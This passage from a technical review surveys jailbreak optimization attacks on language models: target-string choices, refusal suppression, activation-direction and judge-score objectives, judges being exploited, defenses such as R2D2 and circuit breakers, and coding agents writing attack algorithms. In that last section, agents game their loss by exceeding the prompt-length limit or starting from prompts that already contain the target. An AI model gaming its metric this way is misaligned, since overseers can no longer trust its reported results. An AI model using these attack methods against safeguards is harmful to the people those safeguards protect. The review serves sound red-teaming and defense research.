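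The selection takes computing time because the model has to complete every candidate 25 times and a judge has to read each completion. Geisler and colleagues, who ran AdvPrefix for comparison, needed about five minutes per request on two data-center GPUs. A tester has to do this only once for each model and request. The search still optimizes for particular strings, taken from whatever the uncensored models happened to write, so the objective does not reward a failure that begins in some other way.

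### Targets from the model's own samples

A target chosen before the search begins stays the same even as changes to the prompt alter the model's likely answers. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (Xiu, Yang and colleagues, 2025; first released as *Dynamic Target Attack*) therefore replaces the target every few steps. Each round samples a batch of answers to the current prompt and scores them for harmfulness, relevance, usefulness, coherence and the absence of a refusal. The beginning of the best answer becomes the target for the next few steps, with the token-forcing loss averaged over its tokens. The tester no longer has to write the target, and there is already evidence that it can lead to a harmful answer, because the model has continued from it to one at least once. A fixed opening lacks that evidence.

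The argument for sampling targets from the model is that its own answers are much easier to reach. In an example from the earlier version, the fixed target had a log-probability of −52.63 and a sampled one −36.68, which makes the sampled text about eight million times more likely. But these are totals over whole responses, and each additional token lowers the total. Without the lengths, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from one response being longer than the other.

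An experiment on Llama-3-8B gives stronger evidence. The earlier version fixed a budget of 200 optimization steps per request and varied how often the search drew a new target. The attack success rate was 34% with one target for all 200 steps, 85% with a new target every 20 steps, 92% with one every ten steps, and 100% with one at every step. Xiu and colleagues take this to mean that optimization steps are wasted on a target far from anything the model would write. That may well be right, but the search also checked for success after each round, so it had 200 chances to pass when it drew a new target at every step and only one when it kept the same target throughout. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of better targets from the effect of more attempts. The number of answers sampled within each round, at least, mattered little, with a success rate of 90% for one sample and 94% for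 thirty.

Repeated attempts also explain the most striking figure in the paper, a 100% attack success rate on all 40 models tested, including recent ones such as Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. Xiu and colleagues set no limit on the number of rounds in that evaluation, and a search that stops only when its scorer accepts an answer will show 100% as long as it always stops. The number of rounds is more informative. Attacks on Llama-3-8B took about two rounds on average. Attacks on GPT-OSS-20B, on which Tan and colleagues had little success with a short GCG search, took 65 on average and 402 in the worst case. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the average rose from 2 rounds for the smallest model to 56 for the largest.

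With every method capped at 300 steps, the moving target succeeded on 98.8% of requests, averaged over four models, and the best competitor succeeded on 53.2%. Only the moving target used extra sampling in each round, so the cap did not equalize the amount of computation. Its whole evaluation on Llama-3 was still faster, at 3.7 hours compared with 16.1 for GCG and 23.2 for AdvPrefix.

In Xiu and colleagues' comparison, AdvPrefix had a success rate of only 25% on Llama-3-8B. Zhu and colleagues had reported 55% to 70% for suffixes on the same model, and Geisler and colleagues measured 70%. Xiu and colleagues stopped after 300 steps, while the others allowed 1,000 and 500, and they counted successes with their own scorer. Success rates depend on the step budget and the scorer as well as the objective, so comparing them across papers is risky.

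Their scorer is also the main source of bias. It uses the same five qualities to pick targets and to rate the final answers, so any answer it overrates gets an advantage twice. Sampling also biases the search toward failures that are close to what the model already does, and it can miss rarer kinds altogether. If an answer has probability $p$, the chance of seeing it at least once in $N$ samples is $1 - (1-p)^N$, so even 100 samples will find a failure that occurs once in 10,000 answers only about 1% of the time.

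### Making refusal less likely

Instead of asking for a particular answer, a tester can ask the model not to refuse. Zhu and colleagues mention two objectives from 2024, one by Zhou and Wang and one by Xie and colleagues, that treat refusals or harmless answers as negative examples. The earlier version of the moving-target method likewise included a penalty on words typical of refusals. In a simple form of the idea, $F$ is a list of refusal openings and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty:

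$$L_{\text{refuse}}(x) = L(x) + \lambda \log \sum_{f \in F} p(f \mid x)$$

Without the first term, the token-forcing loss, the model can answer in any words that aren't on the list of refusals. The objective still takes little compute, because scoring a few short refusals doesn't require generating text.

Avoiding a refusal isn't the same as producing the behavior of interest. On Gemma-2, only 4% of GCG's attacks with the fixed opening ended in a direct refusal, so suppressing refusals further could hardly have helped. The logarithm makes this worse, because cutting the chance of a refusal from 1% to 0.01% lowers the penalty term by $4.6\lambda$, although at most one answer in a hundred changes. With $\lambda = 1$, that improves the objective as much as making the target opening a hundred times likelier. A penalty of $-\log(1 - P(F \mid x))$, where $P(F \mid x)$ is the total probability of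 the listed refusals, would avoid this distortion because it flattens out as refusals become rare, but it would still not penalize gibberish.

### Aiming at the model's activations

An objective can also do without output text entirely and act on the numbers inside the network. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), by Arditi and colleagues, supplied the means. The researchers took a model's activations, the vectors that each layer passes to the next, and averaged them over harmful instructions and over harmless ones. The difference between the two averages is the *refusal direction*:

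$$d = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

Removing the component along $d$ from every activation made models stop refusing, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests. In a small Qwen model, one successful adversarial suffix reduced the activations' alignment with $d$ on 128 harmful instructions to about the level seen with harmless instructions.

If successful suffixes weaken this signal, perhaps a search could weaken the signal directly and get a successful suffix. Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, tried this by giving GCG a new loss. With $h_p^{(\ell)}(x)$ for the activation at layer $\ell$ and token position $p$, and $A$ for the set of places to be suppressed, it reads

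$$L_{\text{act}}(x) = \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{(\ell, p) \in A} \left( \frac{h_p^{(\ell)}(x) \cdot d}{\lVert d \rVert} \right)^2$$

Cakar and colleagues tried four choices of $A$, ranging from a single layer and position to every layer and position. In a fifth variant, they left out the square so that the search could push the component below zero, not just toward it. They used each loss to optimize one suffix for all requests on Llama-2-7B-Chat over 200 steps. They then scored the answers in three ways: by checking for stock refusal phrases, with the safety classifier Llama Guard, and with HarmBench's judge.

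| Objective or intervention | No refusal phrase | Llama Guard | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| GCG with a fixed opening | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| One layer, one position | 84% | 6% | 4% |
| One layer, one position, pushed below zero | 81% | 3% | 3% |
| One layer, all positions | 81% | 3% | 1% |
| All layers, one position | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| All layers, all positions | 91% | 9% | 1% |
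| Direction removed inside the model | 98% | 54% | 62% |

The search that suppressed the direction everywhere scored 91% when success meant the absence of stock refusal phrases, but 1% by another measure. The low figure is more trustworthy, because even without any suffix, 39% of the answers contained no stock refusal phrase, and neither classifier found any of those answers harmful. Cakar and colleagues rank the objectives by the phrase-based measure. The broadest objective did best on it, so they suggest that refusal may be spread across the whole network. By HarmBench's judge, the narrowest objective did best, with 4%, but differences that small can't support a ranking in either direction.

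The last row shows that it is sensible to aim at the refusal direction, because HarmBench's judge rated most answers harmful when the researchers removed that direction inside the model. A suffix can reduce the component along $d$ only by changing the input, which also alters the rest of the activations, possibly including whatever the model needs to answer the request coherently. The loss doesn't penalize such damage. The experiment used one older model and a short search, so it leaves open whether more optimization would make suffixes as effective as removing the direction.

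The activation loss is appealing as a measure because it can be computed without target strings or generated answers. But the tester still has to choose which instructions define $d$ and where the search suppresses it, and someone still has to read the answers.

### The judge's score as the objective

Geisler and colleagues make the judge's score itself the thing to be maximized. Let $R(y)$ be the score between 0 and 1 that a judge gives to an answer $y$. The objective is the average score over all the answers the model might give:

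$$J(x) = \sum_{y} p(y \mid x)\, R(y)$$

If the judge gives 1 to every answer in $B$ and 0 to all others, $J(x)$ is the total probability of $B$ and the oracle loss is $-\log J(x)$, so the same prompts are best under both. The objective contains no fixed wording, so a successful answer can open with "Here", a heading or even a refusal. Geisler and colleagues found successful answers in which the model declined in its first sentences and then complied, which a search for an affirmative opening would not aim for.

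To use this in GCG, one needs the gradient of $J$ without listing every answer. The judge scores an answer against the original request, not the optimized prompt, so $R(y)$ doesn't change with $x$ and only the probabilities have to be differentiated. Since $\nabla p = p \, \nabla \log p$,

$$\nabla J(x) = \sum_y R(y)\, \nabla p(y \mid x) = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\, R(y)\, \nabla \log p(y \mid x)$$

The right-hand side is an average over the model's own answers, so a tester can estimate it by sampling $K$ answers $y_1, \dots, y_K$, having the judge score them, and averaging $R(y_k)\, \nabla \log p(y_k \mid x)$. This is the REINFORCE method from reinforcement learning. It is normally used to adjust a model's weights, but here the weights stay fixed and the prompt changes.

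With few samples the estimate is very noisy. If every answer scores between 0.8 and 1, for example, the search tries to make all of them likelier, although only the differences between them carry information. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline $b_k$ from each score:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \bigl( R(y_k) - b_k \bigr)\, \nabla \log p(y_k \mid x), \qquad b_k = \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{j \neq k} R(y_j)$$

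The baseline for each answer is the average score of the others, hence the name *leave-one-out*. Subtracting it doesn't bias the estimate. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1 for any prompt, so their gradients add up to zero, and a baseline that doesn't depend on $y_k$ contributes nothing in expectation. The answer's own score does depend on $y_k$, so the baseline must exclude it.

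Suppose the judge scores four answers 1, 0, 0 and 0. The harmful answer gets a weight of $1 - 0 = 1$, and each of the others gets $0 - \tfrac{1}{3} = -\tfrac{1}{3}$. The search makes the harmful answer more likely and the others less likely. If those three are refusals, this amounts to refusal suppression with a new list of refusals sampled from the model at every step. If all four answers score 0, all the weights are zero and don't favor any direction for the search. Geisler and colleagues therefore add a small constant to the baseline, so that in this case the search moves away from every answer it has sampled.

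To save computation, the method generates and judges answers only once per step. It then scores each of GCG's candidate swaps by how much the swap changes the probabilities of those same answers, with the weights held fixed. A step on Llama 3 took 2.6 to 13.2 seconds, depending on the length and harmfulness of the answers, compared with 1.3 seconds for ordinary GCG. For the same total running time, the new objective still mostly performed better.

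Geisler and colleagues tested it on 200 HarmBench requests with GCG and with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD optimizes a blend of tokens at each position, then rounds each blend to a real token.

| Model | GCG, fixed opening | GCG, judge score | PGD, fixed opening | PGD, judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% | 56% | 82% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% | 54% | 84% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% | 17% | 22% |
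| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% | 57% | 69% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% | 87% | 94% |

Replacing the fixed opening doubled the success rate on Llama 3 with GCG but raised it by only 12 points with PGD. PGD had already done much better than GCG with the fixed opening, so poor results that seem to come from the target can partly come from the search method.

Most of the benefit also seems to come from using the new objective to choose among candidates, and less from the gradient derived above. On Llama 3, Geisler and colleagues had GCG propose swaps using the old gradient, computed from the fixed opening, and used the new objective only to pick the best one. This matched or nearly matched the full method. Even random swaps, filtered by the new objective, beat ordinary GCG by a wide margin.

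### What a seed brings back

The fixed opening is a special case of this estimator. Take a single "sample" that is always the target string $t$, give it a score of 1 and leave out the baseline. The estimate becomes

$$\hat{g} = \nabla \log p(t \mid x) = -\nabla L(x)$$

which is the downhill direction of the token-forcing loss. The bias lies in the sampling. An honest sampler would produce the opening only as often as the model writes it, and the judge would score what came next. If the opening has a probability of one in a million and leads to harm 10% of the time, its proper weight in the average is one in ten million. The fixed objective sets that weight to 1.

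Random sampling alone is nearly useless at the start, though, because a well-trained model refuses almost every time. A handful of answers will all score 0, and those scores only show the search what to avoid. Geisler and colleagues therefore add answers that weren't sampled at random. At each step they use up to four answers: a random sample, the answer from greedy decoding, the most likely harmful answer seen so far, and a *seed*, which is usually the old affirmative opening. They also give the seed a score of at least 0.5, because HarmBench's judge tends to give short openings a 0.

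At the start, the scores might be 0.5 for the seed and 0 for each of two refusals, which gives leave-one-out weights of 0.5 for the seed and −0.25 for each refusal. Until the model first produces something harmful, the search pushes toward "Sure, here is" and away from the current refusals, much as the older objectives do. The search therefore still starts from the tester's wording.

How long this influence lasts depends on the model. In one run on Llama 3, a random answer was harmful by the seventh step and the greedy answer by the seventeenth. After that, the seed became less likely again as the search followed the model's own harmful answers. Tests with parts of the sampler left out also suggest that the search relies on more than the seed. Adding only a random sample to the seed left the success rate on Llama 3 at about 35%. Adding the stored harmful answer raised it to 56%, and adding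 the greedy answer raised it to 73%.

The seed matters much more on a model that rarely produces a first harmful answer. Geisler and colleagues attacked a version of Llama 3 defended with circuit breakers, a kind of training that disrupts the model's internal states when it starts to produce harmful content. They also combined both objectives with openings from AdvPrefix. This separates the effect of the opening from that of the judge.

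| Objective | Opening used as target or seed | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-forcing loss | Fixed | 35% | 2% |
| Token-forcing loss | Chosen by AdvPrefix | 70% | 14% |
| Judge score | Fixed | 73% | 23% |
| Judge score | Chosen by AdvPrefix | 81% | 48% |

On the undefended model, a better opening alone did almost as well as the judge's score with the old opening. On the defended model, neither change was enough by itself. Swapping the seed there also doubled the success rate of an objective that in theory doesn't depend on wording.

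Geisler and colleagues report a headline rise in attack success rate from 2% to 50% against this defense. They got the 50% by seeding the search with harmful answers from earlier successful attacks on the undefended model. This was possible only for requests where such an attack had succeeded, so the two percentages refer to different sets of requests. The 48% in the table is not restricted in this way and supports nearly the same conclusion. The defended model also tended to stutter late in its answers, which may make some of these answers less useful to an attacker than the judge's verdict suggests.

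The objective is consistent in principle, but only approximately so with four hand-picked answers. The weights depend on which answers are included, so the loss at one step isn't strictly comparable with the loss at another. Geisler and colleagues found that the loss still tracked progress well, and they used a separate measure, centered on the greedy answer, to decide which prompt to keep.

### When the judge is wrong

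A judge that only counts successes after a search makes mistakes at a certain rate. Once the search optimizes the judge's score, it also looks for the mistakes. Write $Y$ for the event that the judge says yes. Then

$$P(Y \mid x) = P(Y \text{ and } B \mid x) + P(Y \text{ and not } B \mid x)$$

and the search can raise either term. Suppose one prompt leads to harmful answers that the judge recognizes 30% of the time and to false alarms 2% of the time, while another leads to 10% and 40%. The judge's score favors the second prompt, 0.50 to 0.32, although it produces a third as much of the recognized behavior. An error rate measured on ordinary answers says little about this, because the search doesn't produce ordinary answers.

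The PGD experiments allow a check, because Geisler and colleagues used a smaller judge during the search and HarmBench's main judge for the final count. With answers cut off at 128 tokens for both judges, the success rate measured by the smaller judge was on average 3 percentage points higher than the main judge's when the search had aimed at the fixed opening, and 13 points higher when it had aimed at the smaller judge's score. On Gemma 1.1 2B, changing the objective raised the success rate from 66% to 96% by the smaller judge's count, but only from 58% to 70% by the main judge's. Averaged over the five models, the gains were 17 and 8 points, so less than half of the improvement appeared in the main judge's count. When the main judge was given up to 512 tokens of each answer, the average gain by its count was 16 points.

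The GCG results have no such check, since the same judge guided the search and scored the outcome. Geisler and colleagues printed a random selection of successes and saw no systematic problem, but at least one of those successes looks doubtful. When asked how to download pirated files without getting caught, a Gemma model gave instructions that begin by advising the reader to choose legal content and avoid copyrighted material. Zhu and colleagues would probably have called that answer unfaithful.

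The risk may be greater when the search can use the judge's derivatives as well as its verdicts. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *NonTextual Target Attack*, maximize the probability that a safety classifier assigns to the label "unsafe". Text is discrete, so they alternate between two smooth problems. First they adjust a numerical representation $z$ of the model's current answer to lower

$$-\log S(z) + \lambda \, D(z, z_0)$$

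where $S$ is the classifier's probability of "unsafe", $z_0$ represents the current answer and $D$ measures how far the meaning has moved. Then they adjust the prompt so that the model's output comes closer to the altered answer. They report an average success rate of 96.8% on AdvBench requests after 100 steps, over 40 points better than the strongest earlier methods.

Huang and colleagues prove that solving the two problems in turn also solves the original one, but only for an idealized model with continuous inputs and outputs, and only if some prompt can produce the altered answer. In practice, the penalty $D$ encourages such an answer but does not guarantee it. The first step also closely resembles an attack on the classifier. *HotFlip* followed a classifier's gradient to find text that the classifier would mislabel, and the representation $z$ can move far more freely than text can. Huang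 and colleagues guard against mislabeling by turning $z$ back into text at intervals and classifying it again, and they report that the results hold up with other judges. These checks matter more here than they would for a fixed opening, because the classifier alone now defines success.

A model's developer could even exploit the judge's errors. Because an attacker's judge is imperfect, *Proactive defense against LLM Jailbreak* (2025) proposes training a chatbot to give harmless answers that look like compliance. A search guided by a judge fooled by these answers would stop early and report a success. This would hinder an attacker, but it would also lead a tester who relied on the same judge to record a false failure and stop looking before finding a real one.

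## How does the choice of target change which models and defenses look safe?

Testers who compare models usually run the same search with the same target string on all of them, but models differ in how likely they are to produce that string. Suppose that under some prompt two chatbots each comply with a harmful request 20% of the time. The first opens all its complying answers with the target "Sure, here is", while the second opens only one in a thousand that way. The target then has a probability of 0.2 in the first model and 0.0002 in the second, which gives token-forcing losses of 1.6 and 8.5. The search must lower the loss much more on the second model and will fail there more often, although the two models are equally unsafe.

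Llama-2 and Llama-3 looked equally robust when Zhu and colleagues attacked them using the fixed opening as the target. When they used target openings chosen for each model and request, their attacks succeeded more than twice as often on Llama-3 as on Llama-2.

### A defense trained against GCG

Adversarial training, in which developers attack a model during training so that it learns to resist, can systematically produce the same distortion as accidental differences in style. The best-documented case is R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), which Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) built to show how their benchmark, *HarmBench*, could help improve defenses.

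GCG took about 20 minutes to produce one prompt for a model of this size, too long to start afresh at every training step. Mazeika and colleagues therefore kept a pool of 180 prompts, each with its own target string $t$. At each of 500 training steps they drew eight prompts from the pool, improved them with five steps of GCG against the current model, and then updated the model. Besides ordinary chat training, the update used two losses:

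$$L_{\text{away}} = -\log\bigl(1 - p(t \mid x)\bigr), \qquad L_{\text{toward}} = -\log p(r \mid x)$$

Here $r$ is a fixed refusal. The first loss penalizes the model for making the target string likely, and the second rewards it for making the refusal likely.

The away loss penalizes only one wording, the target string. Once that string has a probability of one in a million, the loss is about 0.000001 and training can barely reduce it further, even if other harmful answers remain likely. The toward loss is broader, because a refusal with a probability near 1 leaves almost no probability for any other answer. But it acts only on the prompts in the pool, which all consist of a request and a run of odd tokens. Whether the model also refuses requests in other forms depends on how well the training generalizes.

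The table gives attack success rates on HarmBench's 400 text requests for R2D2, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Zephyr 7B, a chatbot built from the same base model as R2D2 but without this defense. In PAIR and TAP, a second language model rewrites the request in ordinary language, reads the reply and tries again.

| Attack | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 69.5% | 5.5% | 32.5% |
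| AutoDAN | 75.0% | 17.0% | 0.5% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 66.0% | 13.6% | 0.8% |
| PAIR | 58.8% | 48.0% | 9.3% |
| TAP | 66.5% | 60.8% | 9.3% |

R2D2 looks safer than Llama-2-7B-Chat when tested with GCG, which succeeded about one-sixth as often against R2D2, but much less safe when tested with TAP, which succeeded more than six times as often. The contrast is starker on the 200 requests without added context or copyrighted text, where GCG never succeeded against R2D2 and TAP succeeded 76.5% of the time. R2D2's training did more than suppress a few strings, since it also reduced the success of AutoDAN and human-written jailbreaks, neither of which it had included. Mazeika and colleagues noted that the training helped less against attacks unlike GCG, and suggested training on several kinds of attack.

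Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, then tested R2D2 with an attack adapted to it. They used 50 AdvBench requests and counted a success only when GPT-4 gave the answer its highest harmfulness score. Their usual method combines a handwritten prompt template with a random search, which changes a few tokens at a time and keeps any change that makes "Sure" more likely as the first word of the answer. On R2D2, the template alone succeeded for 8% of requests, and adding the search raised this only to 12%. They reasoned that R2D2 had learned to refuse one particular prompt layout, so they wrote a template with a different layout that included an example answer to imitate. The new template succeeded for 90% of requests without any search. Adding the search, with a target first word that suited the new template, raised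 the rate to 100%.

The target string does not explain all of this, because most of the gain came from the new template before any search had begun. Andriushchenko and colleagues also did not report a search for the old word with the new template. The R2D2 results show that a model can resist one kind of search and still be easy to jailbreak. Geisler and colleagues' test of circuit breakers is better evidence for the effect of the objective alone, because they kept GCG as the search and changed only the objective and its opening.

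### Newer defenses and other kinds of prompt

Researchers still use R2D2 as a baseline. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026), for example, applies it to Llama-3.1-8B and two smaller models. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, warns that adversarial training can overfit to the attacks it uses, and recommends testing with adaptive attacks and attacks held back from training.

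Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues ran such a test on several defenses in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026). Besides GCG, they used *inpainting*, an attack that uses a diffusion language model, which can fill gaps anywhere in a text. The attacker supplies a harmful answer and has the model write prompts that could plausibly come before it. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B on 100 requests. In the last column, a request counts as broken if any of five attacks succeeded.

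| Defense | GCG | Inpainting | Any of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 98% | 100% |
| Continuous adversarial training (perturbs embeddings) | 4% | 88% | 88% |
| Latent adversarial training (perturbs activations) | 9% | 94% | 94% |
| Circuit breakers | 3% | 92% | 94% |
| MixAT-GCG (perturbs embeddings and tokens) | 4% | 77% | 77% |
| Distributional adversarial training | 8% | 32% | 36% |

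A tester who ran only GCG would rank circuit breakers first and see little difference between the defenses. But inpainting succeeds on most requests against four of them. Inpainting also starts from a fixed harmful answer, so this result again reflects the kind of prompt more than the target.

The last defense in the table is Hu and colleagues' own. It trains the model on prompts written by a diffusion model, but its loss has the same two parts as R2D2's: one lowers the probability of a fixed harmful answer, and the other raises the probability of a refusal. A defense can therefore use fixed strings in its loss and still work, at least if the prompts are varied enough. When Hu and colleagues increased the number of prompts per request from 1 to 16, the success rate of inpainting fell from 54% to 22%. However, inpainting produces the kind of prompt they had trained the model on, just as GCG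 did for R2D2, so the 32% in the table may make the defense look stronger than it is. The defended model's compliance rate on a test for excessive refusals also fell, from 66% to 46%.

A defense can also look safe because the search for attacks was weak. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examines StruQ, a defense against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in data that the model is processing for someone else. StruQ's own evaluation tests whether hidden text can make the model print a fixed phrase instead of doing its task. Nasr and colleagues kept the same target but used reinforcement learning to find the hidden text, and got past the defense. Printing the phrase is itself the failure in this case, so the choice of target was not the problem.

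### Letting AI agents minimize the loss

If testers can miss failures by searching badly, better search algorithms should help, and the token-forcing loss is a convenient score for developing them. In *Claudini* (2026), researchers gave coding agents, mainly Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the code and results of more than 30 published methods and had them write new search algorithms rather than jailbreak prompts. In each round, the agent wrote an algorithm, ran it with a fixed amount of computation, looked at the average loss and tried again.

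In the main experiment, the algorithm had to find a 15-token prompt that produced a target sequence of ten random tokens. Random targets have no meaning that a method could exploit, so a low loss should reflect the quality of the search. Claude went through 100 rounds on three models. For comparison, the researchers used a standard tuning program to try 100 settings for each of the 25 best published methods. On new random targets for Qwen-2.5-7B, the average loss was 2.45 for the best tuned method, 0.26 for Claude's best algorithm, and 0.24 for an algorithm written by Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. Most of the progress came from combining and tuning published ideas. Claude's best loss on the training targets was 0.12 when it started with the full library and 2.12 when it started with GCG alone.

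The researchers then tried the algorithms on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection. The attack had to make the model output the word "Hacked". Claude's best algorithm succeeded on 100% of the 50 test instructions, compared with 82% for the best tuned method, even though no agent had worked on this model or task. On the 8-billion-parameter version, the best algorithms from Kimi and Claude reached 92% and 84%.

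In a separate experiment, Claude developed algorithms directly against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that checks whether messages violate a safety policy. The target string made the model skip its reasoning and declare a harmful request safe. The researchers optimized each method on one request and evaluated it on 40 others.

| Method | Loss on the training request | Loss on the other requests | Attack success rate |
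|---|---|---|---|
| TAO (published) | 0.01 | 1.23 | 30% |
| MAC (published) | 0.03 | 1.02 | 40% |
| I-GCG (published) | 0.02 | 0.91 | 48% |
| Claude, first run | 0.30 | 0.37 | 75% |
| Claude, second run | 0.13 | 0.23 | 80% |

The published methods had the lowest losses on the training request and the lowest success rates. On requests the search had not used, lower loss did carry over to behavior, and the five methods rank in exactly the same order by loss as by success rate. But in both experiments the target string contains the failure itself, either the injected word or the wrong verdict. *Claudini* doesn't test whether a lower loss on "Sure, here is" leads to more harmful answers, and Zhu and colleagues had found that it did not.

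The agents also found ways to lower the score without improving the search. Within eight attempts, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was starting the search from a prompt that already contained the target, which was possible because the prompt was longer than the target. This gave the lowest loss on new random targets, 0.04, but the same algorithm did worse on Meta-SecAlign-70B than the best tuned published method. Another GPT-5.5 algorithm, with a loss of 2.10, reached 92% on that model. In the first safeguard run, after about 95 versions, Claude began to exceed the allowed prompt length, try many random seeds and start from its previous best prompt. The training loss fell sharply, but these versions were not effective on the held-out requests.

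The researchers argue that every new defense should at least withstand this kind of automated search. This test would expose defenses that only slow GCG down. But an agent that just minimizes the loss for one string in one prompt layout could miss the kind of weakness that Andriushchenko and colleagues found in R2D2.

### The lowest loss can pick the wrong suffix

The same problem arises within a single search, which must choose a candidate to keep at every step. A search for one suffix that works on many requests usually keeps the one with the lowest average loss. Suppose one suffix has losses of 0.1, 0.1, 2.5 and 2.5 on four requests, and another has 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 4.0. The first has the lower average, 1.30 compared with 1.45. But a loss below 0.69 means the whole target string has a probability above one half, which guarantees that greedy decoding will produce it. The second suffix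 reaches that level on three requests and the first on only two. Lowering the loss further on requests where the search has already succeeded still improves the average.

*Breadth Beats Depth* replaces a single 500-step run with ten runs of 30 steps, then continues the four most promising suffixes for 50 steps each, for the same total. It also changes how suffixes are chosen. It first counts the training requests whose loss is below a threshold, then ranks the suffixes that do well on this count by a mix of the average loss and the loss on the hardest requests. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, GCG's attack success rate rose from 43.7% to 78.7%. When the method used this rule throughout the search but picked the final suffix by average loss alone, the rate was only 55.0%.

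Xiao (2026), in *TACS*, a paper by one of the researchers behind *Breadth Beats Depth*, describes the fault as "selection-stage reward hacking". Reward hacking means raising a score without achieving what the score stands for. In Xiao's runs on Llama-3-8B, the loss kept falling after about step 350 while the attack success rate hardly rose. TACS therefore scores each candidate suffix $a$ by

$$E(a) = L(a) + \beta L_{\text{first}}(a) - \gamma \Delta(a)$$

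where $L$ is the usual loss, $L_{\text{first}}$ the loss on the beginning of the target, and $\Delta$ an estimate of how much the next step could improve the suffix. After a warm-up period, a further correction penalizes candidates that this score favors much more than a simpler one does.

With the same number of steps, GCG succeeded on 20.5% of requests and TACS on 96.0%. GJO, a variant of GCG that drops some of the target string's constraints, reached 61.5%. Xiao attributes GCG's lower rate to short-sighted selection, but TACS still reached 80.5% without its trajectory-aware term, so that term explains only part of its advantage over GCG. TACS's score is still based entirely on the model's probabilities for the target string, so TACS searches for that string more effectively but doesn't measure the behavior any more directly.

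Low-loss candidates can also be redundant. Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2026), in *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*, generated a large pool of suffixes and chose 100 to test by checking the model's actual answers. Choosing only by lowest loss gave many near-copies of the same suffix. Choosing half by loss and half from random points in the search raised the success rate in this test from about 78% to 86%.

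### What a result on one model says about others

Zou and colleagues' original GCG experiments gave the impression that a suffix optimized on one model would often work on others. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025) tested this on 13 open models in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*. They optimized three suffixes on each of three groups of models that Zou and colleagues had used, with affirmative openings to 25 AdvBench requests as the targets. They measured how much each suffix raised the share of answers that Llama Guard classified as harmful.

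Transfer was poor and inconsistent. The average increase was close to zero on all six models that developers had trained for safety with preference optimization, which teaches a model to favor answers that people or other models rate more highly. Suffixes did not transfer reliably even between the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2-Chat. Meade and colleagues reproduced Zou and colleagues' results for the models they retested, and attributed their different conclusion to their wider range of models.

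Optimizing directly on the preference-trained models often failed as well. On Llama-2-13B-Chat, the average increase was 4 percentage points after up to 24 hours of search per suffix. Models trained only to imitate example answers were much easier to attack, although several of them refused ordinary harmful requests almost as reliably. After 100 steps, the increase was at least 40 points on most of these models but zero on the preference-trained Llama-2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B-β. One small preference-trained model was as easy to attack as the models trained by imitation, so the training method doesn't fully explain the difference.

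Suffixes from the newer searches transfer better on average, but their success still varies widely between models. The suffixes that *Breadth Beats Depth* optimized on Llama-2 succeeded on 93.2% of requests to a Mistral model and 7.2% of requests to Gemma-7B. Xiao's suffixes from Llama-2 worked on 82.3% of requests to Vicuna but only 5.2% of those to Llama-3, even though the same method broke Llama-3 96% of the time when it optimized on that model directly. A low transfer rate is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

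A high rate on one model or a result from a single run is equally hard to generalize. Two of the three suffixes that Meade and colleagues optimized jointly on the two Llama-2 models drew no harmful answers from either. A tester who had made only one suffix could have reported a complete failure or a partial success, depending on chance. Meade and colleagues ask researchers to report a stated number of runs on many models. Their own experiments always used the same kind of opening, so their results don't separate a model's resistance to harmful requests from its reluctance to begin that way.

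### The case for a fixed target

Fixed targets take less compute than their replacements, because a search can score a prompt without generating an answer. They are also easier to reproduce, since anyone with the model, the prompt and the string can recompute the loss, while a judge makes errors that a search can exploit. Using a second judge for the final count only partly solves this problem, because the two judges can make the same errors. HarmBench supplies one classifier for use during a search and another for scoring, but the search classifier also made 26 of the scoring classifier's 41 errors on the validation data.

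Results in this field depend on many small choices, so comparable test setups matter. Mazeika and colleagues found at least nine different evaluation setups in earlier papers on automated attacks. Changing only the number of tokens generated per answer could shift success rates by up to 30% when testers judged answers by stock phrases. HarmBench fixed this number at 512, and *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) still presents the benchmark as a remedy for inconsistent testing, but the remedy is incomplete. *TACS* and *Breadth Beats Depth* both ran plain GCG for 500 steps on Llama-2-7B-Chat and used the same HarmBench classifier, yet they report success rates of 30.8% and 43.7%. If each had also used its own objective for the baseline, the two new methods would be even harder to compare.

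A shared target string is therefore useful for comparing search algorithms on one model. For ranking models or defenses, Hu and colleagues' count of requests for which at least one attack succeeds is more informative. Adding another attack can raise this count but not lower it, so a defense can't gain from being unusually resistant to one string.

A successful attack with a fixed target is also much stronger evidence than a failed one. If the model writes the string and a reader confirms that a harmful answer follows, the model is vulnerable, however arbitrary the string was. Llama-2-13B-Chat looked almost immune in Meade and colleagues' experiments, but it gave harmful answers to all 50 of Andriushchenko and colleagues' requests. The second group also used "Sure" as the target, but they used a different prompt template and started each search from a suffix that had worked on an easier request.

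## Does forcing a backdoor's known output recover the planted trigger?

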